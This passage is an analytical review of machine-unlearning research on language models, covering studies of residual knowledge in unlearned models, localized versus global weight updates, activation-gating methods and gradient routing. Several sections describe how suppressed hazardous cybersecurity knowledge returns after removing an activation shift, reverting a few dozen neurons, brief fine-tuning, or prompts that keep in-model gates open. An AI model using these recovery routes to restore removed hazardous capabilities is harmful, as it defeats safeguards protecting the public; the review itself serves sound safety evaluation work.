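The two random-label runs show why Xu and colleagues wanted internal measurements. Both models predicted almost nothing correctly after unlearning, so accuracy could not reveal that one would recover fully and the other hardly at all. For GA, the internal measures did separate such cases. PCA similarity and CKA stayed high under gentle settings. With a high learning rate and many requests they fell sharply and did not recover, and CKA fell most in the deep layers. (Wang and colleagues found the largest harmful gradients under GA in the shallow layers. The findings are compatible, because deep layers also receive whatever distortion the shallow ones produce.)

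In reversible catastrophic forgetting, both failures of global unlearning occur together. The model becomes useless but still retains much of what it learned. A company could easily mistake this collapse for proof that the data was gone.

A simple change can produce this combination. Suppose unlearning altered only the final layer, so that one meaningless token always got the highest score. The model would output that token after every prompt and its accuracy would be zero, while all the earlier layers went on working as before. Undoing the one change would restore everything. Xu and colleagues express the idea through the approximation

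log p(after) ≈ log p(before) + ∇log p · δ

where δ is the change in the weights. If the gradient is large for some weights, as it can be near the output, a small δ there is enough to ruin the predictions.

When changes are spread over many layers, their effects compound. If each of 32 layers passed on 99 percent of the useful signal, 72 percent would reach the output. At 90 percent per layer, only about 3 percent would. This compounding may explain why some collapses are permanent. The experiments do not test that explanation directly, because they varied the learning rate and the number of requests but not the number of layers changed.

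The evidence that general ability survives unlearning is stronger than the evidence that the target knowledge does. Xu and colleagues' definition of reversibility allows the further training to include the forget set itself. In some runs, forget-set accuracy after further training reached 83.8 percent, above the original 78.9 percent. They suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can strengthen a model's features, but extra training on the same texts could also raise the score, even without unlearning.

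They also report that further training on retained and unrelated text restored the internal measures almost as well as training on the forget set did. From this they conclude that the model had suppressed the knowledge, not erased it. But the first principal component reflects what varies most across texts, so a few abstracts in the training data probably hardly affect it. A model retrained without them might have a PCA similarity of 0.98 to the original. If so, a similarity of 0.98 after unlearning would be evidence that the model can still process scientific prose, but not of whether it still knows the abstracts.

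### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

Testing whether a model retains particular facts requires a measurement specific to those facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) made such measurements for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. They examined publicly available unlearned models and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

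Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' accuracy on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP had fallen towards chance, while their general performance held up. That test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, whereas Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities it gives to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. The change of format matters because unlearning can damage a model's use of the letters, as Fan and colleagues found.

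Shone and Dunlap then looked at individual neurons. Each neuron in a transformer's feedforward layers adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's running internal state. A neuron with an unusually high activation can therefore push the whole computation in one direction. Shone and Dunlap found two ways this lowered the test scores.

Some unlearning methods stop the model from forming the answer. According to Infobae, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text after unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. The noise they add disrupts the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In their comparison, the trigger is any text about cybersecurity. The methods that do best on the standard test work this way.

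GA, NPO, SimNPO and TAR appear to let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that these methods raised the activations of neurons that already responded to all kinds of text. Most activations rose 3- to 50-fold, and under TAR they rose several hundredfold. Because these neurons also respond to harmless text, raising their activations disturbs that text too, which would help explain why Fan and colleagues saw so much damage to written answers after NPO and TAR.

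Shone and Dunlap also intervened in the models to see whether the answers would return. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first on 32 to 47 percent of questions. After they removed a single shift that unlearning had added to the activations, the share rose to 72 to 84 percent. If those percentages refer to the same questions as the main result, the K-FADE and CUT models were not among the 14, and that count understates how many models still had the knowledge.

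In some models, undoing the changes to a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. Changing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The few dozen neurons were more likely blocking knowledge stored elsewhere than storing the answers themselves, because facts are usually spread more widely. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons. This explanation fits an older description by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

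### Guesses and facts outside the forget set

A correct answer can rank first by luck. Suppose a model answers 580 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and guesses whenever it does not know. It knows about 440 of the answers and guessed the other 140 correctly. If unlearning removes all 440 facts but leaves the model's guessing habits unchanged, such as a preference for answers that sound technical, the model still gets the 140 right and guesses about 110 of the 440 correctly. The correct answer therefore still ranks first on about 250 of the 580 questions, or 43 percent.

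A model can thus correctly answer close to "most of the questions it had known" by guessing, without any of the knowledge. Guessing could account for much of the 32 to 47 percent that Shone and Dunlap measured under K-FADE and CUT before their intervention. But it poorly explains the rise to between 72 and 84 percent afterward, because removing a shift in the activations gives the model no information about which option is correct.

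Retaining an answer is also not a failure of data removal if the forget set never contained that answer. *SHRED* (2026) searched the cybersecurity forget texts for keywords from the WMDP answers and found a match for at most 46.1 percent of the questions. That figure overstates the coverage, because one of the matches was the word "special". If the original model knew the covered and uncovered questions equally well, a method could remove everything the texts teach and the model could still rank the correct answer first on more than half of the questions. Shone and Dunlap would have counted that model among the 14.

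A model should still be able to answer some of the questions after unlearning, because they are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined a sample of 128 questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. It therefore estimates that a model with an original accuracy of 58 percent should still score about 30 percent after ideal unlearning, rather than 25 percent.

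These gaps in coverage may explain why backdoor-like methods do best on the standard test. A method that removed only what the forget texts contain would leave the model's answers to questions outside those texts intact, while a disturbance triggered by any cybersecurity text lowers the score on every question. Infobae reports that the researchers similarly think a method that really erased the hazardous information might not do well on current tests.

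The methods still fail if the aim is to remove knowledge, which includes hazardous facts from any source. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model may also rebuild a capability by combining harmless facts that it was meant to keep. The correct answer would then rank first even though the model had stored nothing hazardous.

Ranking four given answers is easier than producing one, and Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. Their results cover particular public models and methods and, as Inc. Russia notes, do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

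### Gradient overlap as a cause of collateral damage

Activations show where the damage ends up, while gradients can show why an update aimed at the target causes it. Let g_f be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. A small GA step of size η raises the retain loss by about

η × ‖g_f‖ × ‖g_r‖ × cos(g_f, g_r)

If the cosine is 0, the step does almost no harm to the retain set, and at 0.5 it does half as much harm as it would if both gradients pointed the same way. Unlike the G-effect, the cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, so it shows how far the two sets of examples depend on the same weights in the same way.

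Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, argue that longer training can reduce this overlap. In grokking, a network memorises its training data, does poorly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly gets much better. Liang and Li took two snapshots of the same image classifier, the best one from before the sudden improvement and one from after it, at around step 500,000. They used five unlearning methods, with the same settings for both snapshots, to remove the influence of 15 or 50 percent of the photographs in two of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection.

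The gradients on the forget and retain sets were less aligned in the grokked networks, and unlearning damaged those networks less, as the formula predicts. But some of the reported advantage existed before unlearning. After SCRUB, a method that trains the network to disagree with its original predictions on the forget set, the larger network's test accuracy was 8 to 9 points higher if it had grokked. The gap was already 7 points before unlearning (80.7 percent compared with 73.7), so only one or two points of it can come from gentler unlearning.

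The forgetting results are also hard to interpret. With 15 percent of the images deleted, SCRUB left a smaller network with 25.1 percent accuracy on the deleted images when applied before grokking and 3.7 percent when applied after. Liang and Li treat the lower figure as better, but a network retrained on the other 85 percent would recognise far more than 3.7 percent of the deleted images. Data removal aims to match that retrained network, so the grokked network may be further from the goal.

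The comparison also does not isolate gradient overlap. A network trained five or six times longer has higher accuracy and a flatter loss, meaning that small changes to its weights raise the loss less, and either difference could protect it from a given update. Liang and Li obtained some of the same benefits without grokking by using a training method designed to find flat regions of the loss, which suggests that flatness accounts for part of the effect.

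Liang and Li report similar advantages for a transformer on a task modelled on TOFU, so the finding is not limited to images. But commercial language models are trained very differently. They are trained on most of their text only a few times and do not go through one clear jump from memorising to generalising. Liang and Li present grokking as a way to study which properties make unlearning easier, and do not recommend such long training in practice. Their work supports gradient overlap as one cause of collateral damage, but does not show how much of the damage this overlap causes in large language models.

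### Information that a model does not use

Researchers often look for surviving knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. Suppose a probe reads the activations for the name "Carmen Montenegro" and correctly predicts historical fiction. The model may still encode her genre, or the probe may have learned from its training examples that authors with Spanish names tend to write historical fiction in this dataset. In the second case, the model supplied only the name. Feng and colleagues warn that some unlearning tests put new information into the model. A trained probe can create a similar problem by contributing information of its own.

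Even if the genre is present in the activations, the later layers may not use it. A probe shows only that someone with access to the activations could extract the fact. To find out whether the model can use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Shone and Dunlap did. A failed probe does not prove that the fact was removed either, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

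A control model that never learned the target would make both kinds of evidence much easier to interpret. For example, a probe might predict the genre of 60 percent of the forgotten authors from the unlearned model's activations. If the same kind of probe gets 58 percent from a model that never saw those authors, nearly all of its accuracy comes from clues in the names and the wording of the questions. If it gets only 30 percent, most of the difference must come from what the unlearned model once learned.

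The same control would show how much of the WMDP result comes from guessing. Researchers could measure how often a never-taught model ranks the correct answer first on the questions that the original model got right. If the share were 43 percent, as in the invented example, an unlearned model that scored 80 percent would clearly have kept some knowledge, while one that scored 45 percent might have kept none. They could also apply an equally large change to the never-taught model's activations, which should not make correct answers appear.

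## Comparisons with narrower updates and with models never taught the target

Global updates often leave the target knowledge in the model and sometimes wreck its general ability, but the cause may be the loss, the learning rate or the way the model stored the knowledge, rather than the global scope. A fair test would apply the same loss to all the weights of one model and to some of the weights of another, train both until they had forgotten the same amount, and then compare their utility and their resistance to relearning. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

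### A model with known storage locations

Researchers can check whether an update hit the weights that store a fact only if they know which weights those are. Checking against another localization method would show only whether two estimates agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose where the facts would be stored before the model saw them. They divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and driver's license numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.

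They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Training on ordinary text could change every weight, but training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. When each group had 1 or 2 percent of the weights, the models did not memorise the details well enough to be useful.

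Three groups supplied the forget set, so 15 percent of the eligible weights stored what the model had to forget. An unlearning method's precision is the probability that a random one of these weights gets a higher change score than a random other weight. A precision of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues scored change in several ways, including how far a weight moved and whether it moved back towards its earlier value, and kept the most favourable result for each method.

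SimNPO was the global method tested. AlphaEdit changes the feedforward weights of a few layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. The fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true locations and applies GradDiff only to those weights. The table gives results for email addresses. The second column shows how many tokens of the forgotten answers the model still predicted correctly given the preceding tokens.

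| Model and method | Forgotten tokens predicted (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

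No method without access to the true locations did noticeably better than chance. The test puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage, because the weights that store the knowledge are scattered at random and every module contains about the same share of them. A method that picks whole modules can score above 0.5 only by also favouring the right weights inside them. Boglioni and colleagues checked for that and found no improvement. A real model might store facts in a more orderly way, or spread them so widely that no small set of weights holds them.

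On the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail the model had to forget. The paper's main text, which concentrates on the smaller model, describes the drop as slight. OracleGrad lowered scores by at most 1.5 points and made the model forget more than SimNPO did, except for phone numbers. This is weaker evidence against global updates than it appears, because MemFlex removed the email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad, with the same small drop, even though its precision in targeting the weights that stored them was 0.500. Accurate targeting of those weights was therefore not necessary to preserve MMLU scores.

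After unlearning with MemFlex, the larger model still ranked the correct token first throughout the answers it was meant to keep, but the probability it gave those answers had dropped to about zero, compared with 99.9 percent under OracleGrad. The model therefore looks intact under greedy decoding but would mostly fail if a user sampled its answers.

OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their losses as well as their scope. On the smaller model, SimNPO weighted its forget loss 300 times as heavily as its retain loss, while OracleGrad weighted its forget loss 5 times as heavily. MemFlex trained for 20 epochs and the other two for 200. Running GradDiff on all the weights, and again on a random 15 percent of them, would have shown how much of OracleGrad's advantage came from its choice of weights.

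To test for relearning, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people whose details it had memorised. They asked it about each of the 100 people it was meant to forget 200 times, and counted a leak if any reply was correct. MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked heavily on email addresses, SimNPO less, and OracleGrad least. AlphaEdit had forgotten little before the fine-tuning, so not all of its leaks are recovered knowledge. On phone numbers and license numbers, SimNPO leaked as little as OracleGrad.

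The two localized methods were generally the easiest to reverse, and the global one sometimes matched the oracle. An update restricted to the wrong weights gives no protection. The email result may also include lucky guesses, because email addresses are often based on people's names and 200 attempts allow many variations. The test did not include a model that had never seen these people, so the number of lucky guesses is unknown.

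### The 2024 experiments on localization

Two years earlier, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that narrower updates help only in some parts of a model. They trained selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, keeping the number of trained weights the same across selection methods. Their facts included the sports of 1,567 athletes. Most of their experiments overwrote a fact, for instance by changing an athlete's sport from basketball to golf, so they tested editing more than removal.

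Some methods select the parts of the network that most affect the output. Training only those parts often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. Guo and colleagues got better results by training the feedforward layers that look up facts. For the athletes, they found these layers by training probes on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport and noting where accuracy rose sharply. Edits to these layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half.

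They argue that output-based methods select the components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so changing those components leaves the fact itself available by any other route. Training the whole model also altered these components more than the lookup layers. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap later saw that the answer still formed in the middle layers of models unlearned with GA and NPO. On this account, residual recall comes from changing the wrong stage of the computation, and this can happen with narrow updates as well as global ones.

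### The same training on fewer weights

A test on reasoning models comes closer to isolating scope. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to school problems (GSM8K), then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The unlearning target was the skill of solving problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. The model was meant to keep its ability in other branches of mathematics and on GSM8K.

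Zhou and colleagues' method, MAST, ranks the model's 112 attention matrices by how much reinforcement learning changed them, in which directions, and how closely that change aligns with the gradient of the forget loss. It then trains the top 96 and freezes the rest of the model. They ran GA, NPO and SimNPO both on all the weights and on only the selected ones, for 50 steps at the same learning rate. The table shows the number of correct answers.

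| Objective and weights trained | Target problems (of 150) | Other mathematics (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| GA, all | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| GA, selected | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| NPO, all | 23 | 54 | 168 |
| NPO, selected | 39 | 80 | 188 |
| SimNPO, all | 20 | 54 | 172 |
| SimNPO, selected | 38 | 75 | 182 |

Under each objective, restricting the update prevented nearly all the collateral damage, but also most of the forgetting. The full and restricted runs used the same number of steps and the same learning rate, but the updates were not equally strong because the restricted runs changed far fewer weights. The full GA update moved the model about three and a half times as far as the restricted one. A gentler full update would also have done less damage.

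The learning-rate sweep allows a better comparison. With the restricted GA update at twice the original rate, the model lost 17 target problems, 6 other mathematics problems and 6 GSM8K problems. With the full update at the original rate, it lost 23, 21 and 16, respectively. The restricted update still did less damage per target problem forgotten, but that may partly be because the model forgot more under the full update, and damage tends to grow faster than forgetting.

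Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where two of the GA runs happened to forget almost the same amount.

| Weights trained | Target problems (of 150) | Other mathematics (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41 | 74 | 171 |
| All | 33 | 46 | 143 |
| Selected, higher learning rate | 32 | 57 | 176 |

This is good evidence that changing every weight adds damage. At nearly equal forgetting, the model solved 28 fewer GSM8K problems after the full update and no fewer after the restricted one. But the restricted update did make the model somewhat worse at this kind of mathematics in general. The model lost 22 percent of the target problems it used to solve and 23 percent of the others.

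Restricting the update also raises the learning rate at which the model collapses, but it does not prevent collapse. Full GA at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ reduced the first model to 13 correct answers on GSM8K. With the restricted update, the model was still usable at 10⁻⁵, but at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ it solved 58 GSM8K problems and 2 target problems.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights. When Zhou and colleagues trained 96 random matrices to a similar level of forgetting, the model solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems, compared with 190 for MAST's ranked matrices. The difference is statistically significant but small. If they drew the random matrices from the same 112, each random set shares at least 80 matrices with MAST's, so the control is a weak test of the ranking. Most of the improvement may come from leaving the feedforward layers unchanged.

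They did not test whether further training would bring the skill back, but their probability measurements give some reason to worry that it would. After full GA, the worked solutions to the target problems became less probable, but the correct final answers became about 2.7 times as probable per token. The restricted update had the same effects on a much smaller scale.

### Locations that go out of date

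Localized methods usually choose which weights to change by examining the model before unlearning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that training can make that choice outdated. They identified which components (single weight matrices in attention or feedforward layers) Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B used for a task, then fine-tuned the models and kept checking which components mattered. When all weights could change, the important components shifted during training, even for a task that a model already did well. They shifted much more in attention layers than in feedforward ones.

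A method that freezes everything outside the originally identified components also freezes others that the model would have come to rely on. In a test on arithmetic, training only the identified components gave better accuracy than training everything, but hardly better than training the same number of random components. Components identified after an unrestricted training run were a better guide to which components to train, but a developer would have to do that run first.

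Most of this work concerns ordinary fine-tuning, but one experiment used unlearning to try to remove either the hazardous biology in WMDP or induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The experiment measured general ability as accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Weights trained | Accuracy on target | General ability |
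|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | All | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Hazardous biology | Random components | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Hazardous biology | Identified components | 26.4 | 45.7 |
| Induction | All | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Identified components | 4.5 | 36.7 |

For induction, both restricted updates removed more of the target ability and preserved more general ability than the global update, and it made almost no difference which components they trained. For biology, the global update preserved the most general ability but removed the least target knowledge, so the biology results don't show which scope offers the better trade-off.

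Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute the identified components' modest advantage in biology to the stability of feedforward layers, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Their criticism therefore applies more to skills, such as the mathematics Zhou and colleagues studied, than to facts about a person. It also gives no reason to think that a global update would remove those facts more thoroughly.

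### Leaving every weight unchanged

Prenkaj and colleagues propose Causal Routing for Unlearning (CRU), which leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds gates that can weaken some activations while the model runs.

The method first passes forget-set examples through the model and records the output of each of the last four layers. It picks the entries of these output vectors, which Prenkaj and colleagues call neurons, that vary most from one example to the next. A small network attached to each of the four layers then takes the layer's output for the current token and produces a number between 0 and 1 for every selected neuron. The neuron's activation is multiplied by that number, so 0 silences it and 1 leaves it alone. Only these small networks undergo training, with the loss

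(average gate on forget text) + λ × (average gate on retain text − 1)²

The first term pushes the gates toward 0 on forget text, and the second pushes them toward 1 on all other text. If the networks could not distinguish the two kinds of text, every gate would settle at 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 1. On the 10 percent TOFU task, the gates averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget text and between 0.79 and 0.85 on retain text, depending on the model. The networks had learned to detect the target topic, but they also weakened some activations on other topics.

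In Prenkaj and colleagues' RWKU runs with Phi-3 Mini, word overlap with the correct answers under adversarial prompts was 0.052 with CRU, compared with 0.250 for the best of the other methods. CRU also lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.1 to 63.6 percent, a larger drop than under any baseline. The gated CRU model was slightly more exposed to membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data.

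Deleting CRU's gates returns the original model exactly, as Prenkaj and colleagues note in their appendix. This contradicts their conclusion that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach", at least for anyone who has the model's files. By Deeb and Roger's definition, CRU removes no information, because the unlearned model consists of the original weights plus the gates. Prenkaj and colleagues report no test of whether further training recovers the knowledge, but an attacker who could delete the gates would not need further training.

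A company that serves the model over the internet can keep the gates in place, so its users would need a prompt that gets past them to recover the knowledge. The RWKU result is encouraging, but the benchmark's adversarial prompts were not written with these gates in mind. An attacker could look for wording that keeps the gates open, or ask chained questions that do not resemble the forget text. CRU is better understood as a topic filter inside the model than as removal of knowledge.

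CRU also shows that a model can collapse without any change to its weights. Prenkaj and colleagues varied how many neurons the gates could affect on the 1 percent TOFU task. Restricting the gates from the most variable 5 percent of neurons to the most variable 1 percent cut Phi's utility from 0.38 to 0.08, compared with 0.41 before unlearning. They explain that the networks compensated for having fewer neurons by closing the remaining gates harder. On the other three models, utility changed by at most 0.05, so a smaller intervention is not always harsher. Phi's collapse came from strong suppression of activations that the model also needed for other answers, not from a global update.

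Location also mattered for CRU, since gates on randomly chosen neurons in the same layers left the models close to their original state. But the neurons CRU selected were not specific to the target. Depending on the model, 27 to 59 percent of them would also have been selected from retain-set examples, which may explain part of the lost utility.

### Models that never learned the target

A model that never learned the target can write fluently and has nothing to recover, so the two failures come from trying to remove the knowledge after it has been learned, not from lacking it. TOFU's retrained models are one example. To build such a model when the knowledge comes from pretraining, researchers have to filter the text and train a new model from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* argues that such filtering also makes openly released models harder to tamper with.

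Filtering depends on finding the relevant text. If a developer labels only half of the documents about a weapon, the model learns from the other half. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this by having the model learn the target in a part of the network that developers can later delete. LACUNA adapts the same technique to store facts about its invented people in chosen weights.

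During ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that forget-set text mainly changes a designated region. Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch with updates from forget-set text directed to the extra neurons, and then delete those neurons. A few steps of training on retained text repair the damage from the deletion.

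They tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. When they labeled only some of these stories, gradient routing outperformed filtering, RMU and another method that deletes part of the network. They attribute this to absorption, in which related knowledge collects in the designated region even when it isn't labeled. In a separate model with 303 million weights, they directed learning about the word "California" to a single entry of the activations. That entry also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the masks applied only to "California".

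Absorption extends the deletion beyond what was labelled, whereas an unlearning update trained on sample texts usually lacks that reach. It can also remove too much, since a developer who wanted the model to forget California might have wanted it to keep Texas. Cloud and colleagues extended the unlearning method to a model with 700 million weights, which is still small by current standards. Developers must also decide what to remove before pretraining begins, so they can't use the method to meet a deletion request about an existing model.

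Gradient routing ends with a deletion as narrow as any localized update, which can work because training has already gathered the knowledge in one place. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier research in which models pruned after normal training quickly relearned the concept they had lost, and suggest that finding the right part of the network after training may be too hard. LACUNA is consistent with this, since only OracleGrad had the locations and the other methods had to estimate them. Boglioni and colleagues therefore recommend confining sensitive data to specific weights during training.

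Relearning tests show how much unlearned models differ from models that never learned the target. On TOFU, further training restored much of the forgotten material in unlearned models, but the same training taught almost none of it to models retrained without that material.

For knowledge from pretraining, the corresponding measure is the number of training steps that an unlearned model and a model pretrained on filtered data each need to reach the original model's score. If the filtered model needs 400 steps and the unlearned model needs 50, the 350-step difference need not come from target knowledge left in the unlearned model. If the filter also removed ordinary virology, the filtered model has to learn that first, and the comparison makes unlearning look worse than it is. A fair control therefore needs a filter that removes the hazardous text but keeps the background knowledge.
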